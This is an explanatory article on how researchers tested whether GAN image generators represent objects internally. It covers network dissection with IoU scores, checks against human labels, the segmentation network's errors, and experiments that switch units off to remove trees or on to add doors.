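# What GAN generators learn about scene structure, and how the claim that they compose objects and textures has been tested

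## How a GAN generator draws a scene, and what it would mean to compose one

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that compete as they learn from a collection of images. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either from the collection or from the generator, and outputs the probability that it came from the collection. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, each improving under pressure from the other. By 2018, generators could draw bedrooms, kitchens and churches that a viewer might take for photographs, although they had never been given labels for beds, stoves or trees. Researchers began to ask whether such a generator represents a bed internally or only produces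 pixels that look like one.

Most of the experiments on that question date from 2018 to 2023. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, have since overtaken GANs in image quality and diversity, according to the review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). GANs still produce an image in a single pass and allow fine control over the result, so the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) counts them as industrially relevant. They are also still being developed. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) presented R3GAN, a simplified design that performs competitively with leading models of its size. Results on the older generators can't be assumed to hold for these newer systems.

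### How training works

Write z for the random input, G(z) for the generated image, x for a training image and D for the discriminator's output. Goodfellow and colleagues defined training as the game

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives training images a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low probability. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights to raise the sum and adjusting the generator's weights to lower it. Because the discriminator is differentiable, the training procedure can calculate how each pixel of a generated image should change to raise D and pass that correction back through the generator's layers.

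Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the game has a single best outcome, in which generated images follow the same distribution as the training images and D equals 1/2 everywhere. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists problems that occur in real training: failure to converge, vanishing gradients, and mode collapse, in which the generator gives the same output whatever its input. After training, developers discard the discriminator and keep the generator.

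The discriminator outputs one number for a whole image, and the formula has no term for objects. Any internal procedure that produced the right images would score equally well, whether or not some part of it corresponded to a bed.

Most of these generators were trained on photographs from *LSUN* (Yu, Seff and colleagues, 2015), which contains about a million images for each of 10 scene categories and 20 object categories. Paid workers answered questions such as "Is this a kitchen" for a small share of the pictures, and classifiers trained on their answers sorted most of the rest, with an average precision above 90%. Each label describes a whole picture. A generator trained on the kitchen folder alone receives no labels, so it has to learn the structure of the images by itself, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) stress in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*.

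### From a vector to a picture

The generator uses a convolutional network to turn an input vector, called the latent code, into an image. Each convolutional layer computes every new value on a grid from a small neighbourhood of positions, usually 3×3, using the same weights at every position. Later generators followed the design in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015), which expanded 100 random numbers into a small grid with many values at each position, then enlarged the grid in four steps to a 64×64-pixel image.

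A layer produces a grid of activations called its feature map. Each position in the grid holds one value per channel, and a unit is one channel taken across the whole grid. Researchers can display a unit as a small greyscale picture, enlarge it and lay it over the finished image to check what it lines up with.

Progressive GAN, from Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, took this design to 1024×1024 pixels for faces and 256×256 for LSUN scenes. Cut off at 256×256, their published layer plan looks like this:

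| Convolutional layers | Grid | Units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 512 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 256 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 128 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 64 |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) |

The code, a vector of 512 numbers, enters only at layer 1, so all information about the layout, objects and colours has to pass through every later layer. At layer 5 the feature map contains 512×16×16 = 131,072 numbers, and each position corresponds to a patch of 16×16 pixels in the finished scene. Karras and colleagues trained the coarse layers first and added finer ones during training, so that the network could learn large-scale structure before detail. In their full-size face model, about nine tenths of the 23.1 million parameters are in layers of 32×32 or coarser.

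StyleGAN feeds the code in differently. In the design that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed, every picture starts from the same learned 4×4 grid. A separate eight-layer network converts z into a second vector, w, also of 512 numbers. Each layer of the generator then receives w in the form of a scale y_s and a shift y_b for each of its units:

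$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here x_i is the grid of unit i, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. The operation replaces the unit's average level and contrast with new ones, which are the same at every position. Each setting affects one convolution before the next setting replaces it. StyleGAN also adds random noise at every layer, which changes details such as the placement of single hairs but not the overall composition.

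BigGAN, introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), splits z into chunks, one per resolution. It joins each chunk to an encoding of a class label and uses the result to set the scales and shifts at that resolution. A variant, BigGAN-deep, sends all of z to every block. Unlike the LSUN generators, BigGAN receives labels. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, and it draws whichever class the user requests. Object structure inside BigGAN is therefore weaker evidence that such structure arises without supervision.

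Each layer of StyleGAN or BigGAN receives a vector, called its layer-wise code. StyleGAN's layers normally all receive the same vector, w, but an experimenter can change it for one layer without changing it for the others. Progressive GAN has no layer-wise codes, so an experimenter must change the whole input code or alter the feature maps directly. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) used layer-wise codes in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* to link early layers to layout and late layers to colour. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) reported a similar order in a more recent StyleGAN.

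### Measuring pictures and objects

The usual score for a generator's output is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They ran the training images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of a late layer. Each set then has a mean m and a covariance matrix C, and with the subscript w for real images the score is

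$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. On a collection of faces, Progressive GAN scored 8.04, better tuning lowered that to 5.25, and StyleGAN reached 4.40. The StyleGANs that Yang and colleagues examined ranged from 2.65 for bedrooms to 6.42 for bridges. FID compares two sets of pictures, so a low value doesn't show what mechanism the generator uses.

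Generated pictures come without labels showing where the objects are, so researchers use a segmentation network, a separately trained model that labels each pixel with an object class. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used one that distinguishes 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The labels are predictions, so the network's mistakes on odd-looking generated pictures affect every measurement that relies on those labels.

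Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two regions match by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. Suppose a unit is strongly active over 200 pixels of a picture and the segmentation network marks 250 pixels as tree, with 150 pixels in common. Together the two masks cover 200 + 250 − 150 = 300 pixels, so the IoU is 150/300 = 0.5. The measure is strict, since the unit scores only 0.5 even though three quarters of its active area lies on the tree and it covers 60% of the tree. Bau and colleagues averaged such overlaps over many generated images and labeled each unit with the concept it matched best, a procedure they call network dissection.

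### Pixel patterns or internal variables

In 2018 Bau and colleagues asked whether objects emerge as "pure pixel patterns without any explicit representation of objects", or whether the generator contains internal variables that correspond to the doors and trees a viewer sees. They also asked whether such variables, if they exist, cause the doors and trees to appear or merely correlate with them.

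Bau and colleagues begin by dividing the generator in two at some layer. The first part computes that layer's feature map from the code, r = h(z), and the second part produces the picture from the feature map, x = f(r). Since r determines x, r must contain the information that there is a tree in the picture. The same is true of every layer and of the code itself, and it would be true of a generator with no intelligible organisation, so showing that a layer contains information about trees is not a discovery. But generators can encode this information differently, and Bau and colleagues looked for an encoding in which the object at a given place depends mainly on one set of units and hardly at all on the rest.

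In StyleGAN, however, a single feature map does not determine the whole picture, because later layers receive their own copies of w and their own noise. A middle layer might determine where the furniture stands but not what colour it is.

Generator units also have to be interpreted differently from the units of an image classifier. A classifier takes a picture as input, so a unit inside it can respond to a tree in that picture. A generator's units are active before any picture exists. Bau and colleagues gave the example in 2020 of a unit that is active where lampshades will appear. Since there are no lampshades yet to detect, the unit is part of the computation that renders them.

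What would it take, then, for a generator to compose a scene? Yang and colleagues offered the picture of an artist who chooses a viewpoint and lays out the room, adds the sofa and the television, and finally settles the lighting and the decoration. Applied to a network, the comparison bundles together four claims of rising strength:

1. A simple model can read a property, such as the position of a bed, out of the generator's internal values.
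2. The property has units of its own, or a direction of its own in the latent code.
3. Changing those units or that direction changes the property in the picture accordingly.
4. An experimenter can recombine parts freely, for instance the layout of one room with the furniture of another.

A probe is a model trained to predict a property from a generator's internal values. A sufficiently powerful probe could succeed on any generator by reproducing the remaining layers and segmenting the resulting image, so its success proves little. Success with a very simple probe is more informative because it means the property can be read from the internal values with little further computation.

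A unit that matches trees closely may still play no part in drawing them if later layers don't use its activity. Finding out requires an intervention, which Radford and colleagues tried in 2015. They drew boxes around 52 windows in 150 generated bedrooms, fitted a simple classifier to find the feature channels active there, and removed all 200 channels that it weighted positively. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. This is evidence that the channels helped control whether windows were drawn, though 200 is a very large set for one kind of object.

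Training does not require a generator to recombine objects and properties freely. The discriminator pushes the generator to match the training collection, and real scenes have regularities, such as doors that appear on buildings and never on trees. Karras, Laine and Aila gave the example of an imaginary collection of faces that contains no long-haired men. A generator that reproduces this collection faithfully has to avoid the missing combination, so sex and hair length cannot vary independently in z. (The vector w can in principle avoid this constraint, because its distribution is not fixed in advance.) A generator could therefore control each of two properties and still be unable to draw every combination of them. Similarly, a generator that fails to draw a door in the sky may still have a variable for doors, since the failure might reflect what real scenes look like.

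Yang and colleagues summarised the 2018 work as a finding that individual units learn to synthesise "objects and textures". "Synthesise" implies that the units control objects and textures as well as match them, so each of the two needs its own intervention tests. The summary does not cover free recombination or layout, which Yang and colleagues regarded as missing from an account based on objects alone.

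## Matching single units to objects, parts and materials

Network dissection began as a tool for image classifiers. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) fed a classifier photographs with a label on every pixel, and checked whether any unit was active in the same places as a labelled object. A generator takes no photographs as input, so Bau and colleagues adapted the procedure in 2018. They generated pictures with Progressive GANs trained on LSUN scenes, labelled the pictures with a segmentation network, and compared the labels with the activations that had produced each picture.

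### From a unit's map to a label

Take one unit in the fourth layer of a living-room generator. Its map has 8×8 positions, while the picture has 256×256 pixels. Bau and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the picture by interpolation and counted the unit as active at every pixel where the enlarged map exceeded a threshold. The active pixels form one mask. The pixels that the segmentation network assigns to a class, such as sofa, form another. The score of unit u for class c is the IoU of the two masks:

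$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here r_u↑ is the enlarged map, t is the threshold, s_c(x) is the segmentation network's mask for the class in picture x, and the bars denote the number of pixels. 𝔼 is the average over random codes z; for the units they illustrated, Bau and colleagues used 1,000 pictures. The averages are taken before the division, so activity in pictures without a sofa also lowers a unit's score. The class with the highest score becomes the unit's label.

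The result depends on the threshold. A low one makes the unit's mask spill over everything near the sofa, and a high one leaves only a few pixels of it. Bau and colleagues chose the value that maximises

$$\frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

The numerator is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one mask reduces the uncertainty about the other. The denominator is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 1 when the masks coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 pixels are sofa and that three thresholds give these results:

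| Threshold | Active pixels | Sofa pixels among them | I/H | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 200 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 220 | 150 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| High | 40 | 40 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The rule selects the medium threshold. Bau and colleagues set thresholds on a separate batch of pictures, so a unit could not score well merely because its threshold had been tuned to the test pictures.

The 2017 and 2020 versions of the method used a simpler rule, with one threshold per unit for all classes. They set it so that the unit counted as active at its top 0.5% of positions (2017) or top 1% (2020). This limits the score for large objects. A unit that is active on 1% of the pixels can't have an IoU above 0.05 with a class that fills 20% of them, even if every active pixel lies on the object. Scores from 2018 and 2020 are therefore not directly comparable.

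### What the units matched

In a dining-room generator, unit 65 of layer 3 matched dining tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and Bau and colleagues could find nothing that the matching regions had in common except that they showed tables. In a living-room generator, unit 37 of layer 4 matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. Other units in these layers matched the same objects. In the dining-room layer, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In the living-room layer, 65 of 512 matched sofas to some degree, so that generator has no single sofa variable.

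The labels varied with the type of scene. The kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. On their project page, Bau and colleagues also list a unit for business suits in the conference-room generator and units for trees, domes, grass and towers in a church generator. They describe unit 365 as one that "draws trees", but the overlap score shows only that the unit is active where trees appear.

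Many of the matches were to parts of objects, and the method encourages this. Bau and colleagues added four classes for every object class, one each for its top, bottom, left and right halves. When they repeated the analysis in 2020 on a kitchen generator, the best layer had 41 units for parts, 19 for whole objects, six for colours and one for a material. They noted that a scene classifier had more units for objects than for parts. However, the labels included 1,452 parts and only 335 objects, so a unit had over four times as many chances to match a part. Both networks were tested with the same labels, so the contrast between them is more reliable than the ratio within either one.

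The kinds of units found varied more between layers than between scenes. In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first layer's output matched objects, except for two biased towards the ceiling. Units for objects and parts were common in layers 4 to 7, and the variety of objects peaked in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 onwards, most labels were materials, edges and colours. The 2020 kitchen generator peaked at layer 5, whereas the classifier had the most object classes in its last convolutional layer. Both networks therefore have their object units at a distance from the pixels, which are the classifier's input and the generator's output.

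Grid size explains some of this pattern. A map in layer 1 has only 4×4 positions, each corresponding to 64×64 image pixels, so even a unit that responded only to lamps could not trace a lamp's outline, and its IoU would be low. In the late layers, few 3×3 convolutions remain before the output, so each activation can influence only a small patch around it, which suits these units better to edges and surfaces than to whole objects such as sofas.

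Bau and colleagues also dissected layer 4 of a bedroom generator at several points during training. The number of matched units, the number of different classes and the average IoU all rose as training went on. They took this as evidence that the model gradually learns the structure of a bedroom. However, some of the increase may come from better labelling of the output, because the segmentation network works best on realistic pictures and the early pictures were crude and low in resolution.

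Two changes to the training design had similar effects. The first was minibatch standard deviation, described by Karras and colleagues. The discriminator calculates how much each of its features varies across a batch of pictures, averages the results into one number, and adds that number to its feature maps as an extra constant channel. It can then easily recognise a batch of near-identical pictures as generated. Bau and colleagues found that this addition increased the number of object, part and material types with matching units by more than 40%.

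Pixelwise normalisation, the other change, acts inside the generator. After each convolution, it rescales the vector of N channel values at every position:

$$b_{x,y} = \frac{a_{x,y}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(a^{j}_{x,y})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here a and b are the vectors before and after rescaling, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adding this step raised the number of units that matched a class by 19%.

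Bau and colleagues concluded that better models have more interpretable units. They compared only one model of each of three designs, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gap. The two changes are also worth considering separately, because in Karras and colleagues' own test on small bedroom models, pixelwise normalisation left the average distance between generated and real image patches practically unchanged (4.01 against 4.02, in thousandths). If the same held for Bau and colleagues' models, the extra 19% would reflect how the network spreads information over its channels, with little change in image quality.

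### How small an overlap counts as a match

The counts above depend on the cut-off for a match. In 2018, Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a class if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and its pixel accuracy (the share of pixels on which the two masks agree) exceeded 0.75.

An IoU of 0.05 is a small overlap. Suppose a unit is active on 300 pixels, the object covers 330, and they share 30. Together the masks cover 300 + 330 − 30 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 30/600 = 0.05. About 90% of the unit's active region lies off the object, and the unit misses 91% of the object. Pixel accuracy is still above 99%, because the masks disagree on only 570 of the picture's 65,536 pixels. The accuracy condition therefore excludes almost no matches when the object is small.

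Whether such an overlap means anything depends on the size of the object. Two unrelated masks of 300 and 330 pixels, scattered at random over the picture, would share between one and two pixels on average. Sharing 30, about twenty times as many, is good evidence of some connection. But if the unit and the object each cover a tenth of the picture, unrelated masks would share 1% of the pixels and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053 and a pixel accuracy of 82%. That passes both conditions by chance. The cut-off is therefore easier to pass by chance for a sofa than for a lamp, and easier still for things that always occupy the same part of the picture. A unit that is active along the top edge in every scene would overlap with ceilings, which might explain the two ceiling units in layer 1.

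The coarse maps have the opposite effect and lower a unit's score. At layer 4 each position corresponds to 32×32 pixels, and interpolation turns an active position into a soft blob. A unit could activate wherever a chair appears and still score badly, because a blob fits a chair's legs poorly. An IoU of 0.34 from an 8×8 map is therefore a better result than it appears.

In their 2017 work on classifiers, Bau and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.04 and reported that other values changed the number of matched units but left the order of the networks stable. If generators behave similarly, comparisons between layers are more reliable than total counts of matched units. A count such as "65 of 512 units match sofas" applies only to the cut-off used to produce it.

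### Comparing the labels with people's descriptions

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For each unit, between five and nine paid workers looked at the pictures that activated it most strongly, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

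Network dissection had given 154 of those 201 units a label with an IoU above 0.05. In 104 cases, the label was the same word people had chosen. Most of the other labels differed slightly, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate, and all 201 of the labels people had written.

That is 97% of the labels the method assigned, but 74% of the units that people could name. The lower figure is close to the 2017 result for classifiers, where raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of nameable units in the last convolutional layer. Neither percentage covers the other 311 units, on which people did not agree, so the check did not measure the accuracy of any labels the method gave them.

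The five rejected labels came from a difference in sampling. People saw a unit's top 20 pictures, while the method used 1,000. One unit's top pictures highlighted mostly sofas, so people called it a sofa unit. In the larger sample it was active mostly on ceilings, so the method labelled it a ceiling unit. Both labels are correct for the pictures they were based on, but a single word can't express that the unit responds mostly to sofas when strongly active and mostly to ceilings when moderately active.

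For another 47 units, people agreed on a name but the method had no confident label. Unit 11, for example, was consistently active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. The segmentation network's fixed list of classes had no label for these bars, so the unit scored poorly for every class. The generator had learned a regularity in its training photographs that has nothing to do with living rooms.

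*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) removed the fixed list. For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, three people looked at the 15 pictures that activated the unit most and described it in their own words. About 8,700 of the units came from two BigGAN generators, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a collection of labelled scenes. These descriptions can be used to check the layer pattern without a segmentation network. Adjectives rose from 7.8% of the words for the earliest layer to 22.8% for the last in the ImageNet generator, and from 5.4% to 13.5% in the scene generator. This fits a change from things to their qualities. However, the share of nouns stayed near half throughout the ImageNet generator and fell only from 53% to 47% in the scene generator, so the change is less complete than the dissection of the living-room model suggests.

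People also agreed less than one might expect from the 201 consistent units. Descriptions of the same BigGAN unit had an average agreement of about 0.25 on a scale that compares the meaning of two texts. Three workers described one unit as "top of a building or bus", "bus ceilings" and "variations of bus and train aisles". They evidently saw something in common, but choosing one class for that unit would be arbitrary.

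### Errors of the segmentation network

The segmentation network is far from accurate. In 2020 Bau and colleagues reported that its average IoU was 54.2% for materials, 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. These averages cover hundreds of classes, and common ones such as beds may score far better. The network's random mistakes will tend to lower the scores of good units.

Systematic errors by the segmentation network can produce false matches between units and objects. Bau and colleagues found this in an older type of bedroom generator, WGAN-GP, which Karras and colleagues had trained as a baseline. Its pictures were often distorted, and the segmentation network labelled patches of them as sky, ground and buildings. Some units were regularly active on those patches, so dissection classified some of them as sky units even though the model generated bedrooms.

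They remedied this by excluding units associated with unrealistic pictures. For each unit, they generated 200,000 pictures, kept the 10,000 that activated it most and computed the FID between those and 50,000 real photographs. Excluding units with an FID of 55 or more removed the spurious labels. They chose 55 for this model and advised that other models would need different values.

The sky labels were easy to recognize as errors because a bedroom has no sky. If the segmentation network had mistaken a distorted patch for a curtain, nobody would have had reason to question the label. The Progressive GANs draw much better pictures, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out. Such mislabeling matters most in comparisons where image quality changes along with the number of matches, as it does during training.

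### Later tests of overlap scores

Later research on labelling units, which most of this literature calls "neurons", has examined which scores reliably measure how well a label fits a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces two tests that use neurons with a known or well-fitting label. One test deletes half of the label's occurrences at random, and the other adds false occurrences until the label is twice as common. A reliable score should fall in both tests, because the label becomes too specific in the first and too general in the second.

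Their illustration uses six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on the pets. IoU is 1 for the label "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so the correct label scores highest. Someone who only checks whether the active pictures fit the label would also give "animal" a perfect score.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on 18 scores, using neurons from vision and language models. Five scores passed, including IoU, which fell for 94% of neurons after the deletions and for over 99% after the additions. Plain accuracy failed both tests. It fell for only 24% of neurons after the deletions and 70% after the additions, because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept, and these count as agreement. For the same reason, a unit that barely overlaps a concept can have a pixel accuracy above 99%. So of the two conditions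 in the 2018 matching rule, only the IoU condition does much to test the label.

The results also apply to the human check, because judging labels by a unit's most activating pictures amounts to measuring what share of its strong activity falls on the concept. That score never fell when Oikarinen and colleagues made the label cover twice as much. If a unit were active only on leather sofas, raters shown its top pictures would accept "sofa", even though that label is too broad. Some of the 149 accepted labels might be too broad in the same way, and the accompanying IoU scores guard against this better than the human check does.

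Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the tests is a minimum requirement. They also measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones for neurons whose function they knew. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.81 for IoU. They suggest that IoU loses information by reducing each activation to on or off.

Sampling error is another limit. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a bound on how far a measured score can lie from the true one when a method picks the best of many labels. For IoU, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples in which the neuron is active or the concept is present. Take 336 candidate labels and 200 such pictures, each counted as one sample. At 95% confidence the bound is then

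$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 336 / 0.05)}{2 \times 200}} \approx 0.15$$

This bound is a worst case, and actual errors are usually smaller. Scores computed over pixels also use more data, though neighbouring pixels of one sofa are far from independent. Even with an error as large as the bound, the table unit, which scores 0.34, would still pass the 0.05 threshold, but a unit for a rare object that barely passes it might not.

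Yan and colleagues also relabelled the neurons of a classifier a hundred times on resampled sets of pictures. Network dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that matches neurons to words through a model of images and text. They suggest that network dissection benefits from using location in the picture. The stability suggests that the labels are not due to chance in the choice of pictures, but a systematic error in the segmentation network would produce equally stable labels.

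A single best label can also leave out much of what a unit does. Newer methods search for combinations, and La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, treat network dissection as the simplest case, with one concept per label. A combined label might read "(cat or car) and white". La Rosa and Gilpin showed that the usual search for combinations is itself unreliable: when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the labels it had found were not the best available. They studied classifiers, but the unit that people called "sofa" and the method called "ceiling" is an obvious candidate for such a label. (Whether single units are the right thing to label at all is a separate dispute.)

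A neuron whose label passes a test on new pictures may still respond to many other things. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labelled 64 neurons of a scene classifier, then collected new pictures of each concept and confirmed a label if at least 80% of them activated the neuron. It confirmed 32 labels. One confirmed neuron, labelled "snowy mountain", was active on 95% of pictures of snowy mountains but also on 53% of pictures of other things. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) notes that a high average activation on a concept does not make a neuron specific to it, and adds measures that compare the neuron's response to the concept with its response to unrelated pictures.

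In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on unit 314 of a kitchen image generator, which had been labelled as matching part of a window. They recorded the unit's peak activation in 800 pictures with a large window and 800 without. A simple threshold on that activation predicted whether a picture would contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But large windows often appeared when the unit was inactive, and they suggested that other units could also produce windows.

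## Switching units off and on

Matching alone can't show that a unit helps produce an object, so in 2018 Bau and colleagues also intervened on the units. They stopped the generator partway, overwrote the activations of chosen units, and let the later layers finish the picture. They then compared the result with the picture the same code normally produces.

### Measuring the effect of a set of units

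Let U be a set of units in one layer and P a set of positions on its grid. The feature map splits into the values of U at P and all the other values, r_rest. If f stands for the later layers, ablation replaces the chosen values with zero and insertion replaces them with fixed high values k:

$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

The constant k has one entry per unit and depends on the object. For doors, each entry is that unit's mean activation where the generator draws doors, with more weight on positions that a door fills more completely.

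The average causal effect (ACE) of U on a class c is the amount of c in the picture with the units forced on, minus the amount with them forced off. Bau and colleagues divided this by the normal amount, so that rare and common classes could share a scale:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]}{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]}$$

Here s_c is again the segmentation network's mask for the class, and the average 𝔼 now runs over positions as well as codes. If trees normally cover 10% of the pixels in a set of church pictures, 30% after insertion and 2% after ablation, the effect is (0.30 − 0.02)/0.10 = 2.8.

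Of that 2.8, insertion accounts for 2.0 and ablation for 0.8. Ablation can add at most 1, which happens when it removes every tree, whereas insertion could add up to 9 in this example. A second set of units that raised tree cover to 36% when inserted and lowered it only to 8% when ablated would also score 2.8, even though removing them has little effect on the trees. So a high ACE mostly shows that units can produce an object. Only the ablation part shows whether the object depends on them, and Bau and colleagues reported that part for their removal experiments in conference rooms.

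### Searching for the units

Objects tended to depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues looked for sets of units. A layer of 512 units has about 4×10³⁵ possible sets of 20, far too many to try. They instead gave each unit a continuous weight α_u between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the intervention. A partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − α_u, and a partial insertion moves the activation a fraction α_u of the way to k_u. For a unit with an activation of 4, a k_u of 8 and a weight of 0.25, ablation gives 3 and insertion gives 5.

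Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together to minimise

$$-\,\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second is an L2 penalty that discourages large weights, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with weights proportional to the overlap (IoU) scores from network dissection. The unit with the highest IoU for the class gets a weight of 1, and a unit with half that IoU gets 0.5.

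Most positions in a church picture are of no use in the search for door units, because no setting of the units would make a door appear there. Bau and colleagues therefore trained on equal numbers of positions that already had a door and positions that had none but would gain one if all 512 units were set to k. For the final measurements they dropped this selection, ablating units across the whole picture and inserting them at random positions.

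At the end they kept the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero, so that they could compare different objects and generators on equal terms. The comparison is less equal than it looks, because an L2 penalty favours spreading weight over units that do the same job. For two interchangeable units, the penalty is 0.71 if both weights are 0.5, but 1 if the weights are 1 and 0. If an object has 60 nearly equivalent units, the search will tend to use them all, and limiting the selection to 20 will leave the other 40 switched on.

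### Removing trees, people and furniture

In a church generator, ablating more units from the top of the tree list removed more of the trees and left the buildings in place. The same list was used for every picture. The effect does not depend on the list having been optimised to remove trees. In 2020 Bau and colleagues skipped the search and zeroed the 20 units in layer 4 with the highest IoU for trees, which cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures.

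Both versions depend on the segmentation network, which helped to choose the units and then scored the outcome. Half-erased objects can cause errors, because a shrunken chair that the network no longer recognises counts as removed. The search could also, in principle, find weights that fool the network while the trees stay visible. The 2020 article includes an example of such fooling, in which an imperceptible change to a photograph made a classifier label a ski resort as a bedroom. This is a less likely source of error, because the search can adjust only 512 numbers, which are shared by all pictures, and in the published examples the trees have visibly gone.

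Removing about half the trees is a modest effect compared with another result in the same article. In a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, zeroing the 20 units most important to a type reduced the average accuracy of telling that type from the others to 53.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Keeping only those 20 and zeroing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6% on average. The comparison is loose, because the classifier's units were chosen for their measured effect and the tree units for their overlap with trees. Still, the classifier evidently relied on few units to recognize a scene type, and nothing in the tree result suggests that the generator relied on so few to produce trees.

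When the trees disappeared, walls and windows took their place. Bau and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the generator models more of the scene than it shows, including parts of the building that a tree would hide. A simpler possible explanation is that the eleven convolutional layers after layer 4 extend the neighbouring wall into the gap in the same way that they draw any wall. Checking whether building units in layer 4 are active where a tree appears, before any ablation, would help to decide between the two explanations.

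In generated pictures of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues looked for a set of 20 units for each of five object classes, then switched off each set in 1,000 random pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows vanished. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but seldom disappeared.

They also ablated 20 window units in generators for five types of scene. Windows were easy to remove only in the conference room. Elsewhere they became smaller or fewer, or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings. Bedroom windows were as hard to remove as conference-room tables and chairs.

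### Adding doors

Insertion tests whether units can produce an object where there was none. In the church generator, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in layer 4 to their door values at a single position, changing 20 of the layer's 32,768 numbers.

Switching on the 20 units often added a door to a building. Although the inserted values were always the same, each door's size, orientation, material and style suited its building. The 20 units therefore seem to determine that there is a door, while the surrounding activations determine its appearance. Where a door already existed, the insertion could make it bigger. At most positions nothing appeared. Doors appeared most readily where the building had a window or bare brick, and never in the sky or on trees.

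The 2020 experiment chose both the units and the inserted values differently. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by their IoU with doors, set each to the level it naturally exceeds at 1% of positions, and tried every position in 10,000 pictures. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and almost impossible to add to trees or sky, so neither the search nor one particular constant can explain the result. Bau and colleagues also built a painting program in which each brush stroke switches on or zeroes the 20 units for a concept. When a user painted a dome over a church's steeple, the program produced a church with a dome.

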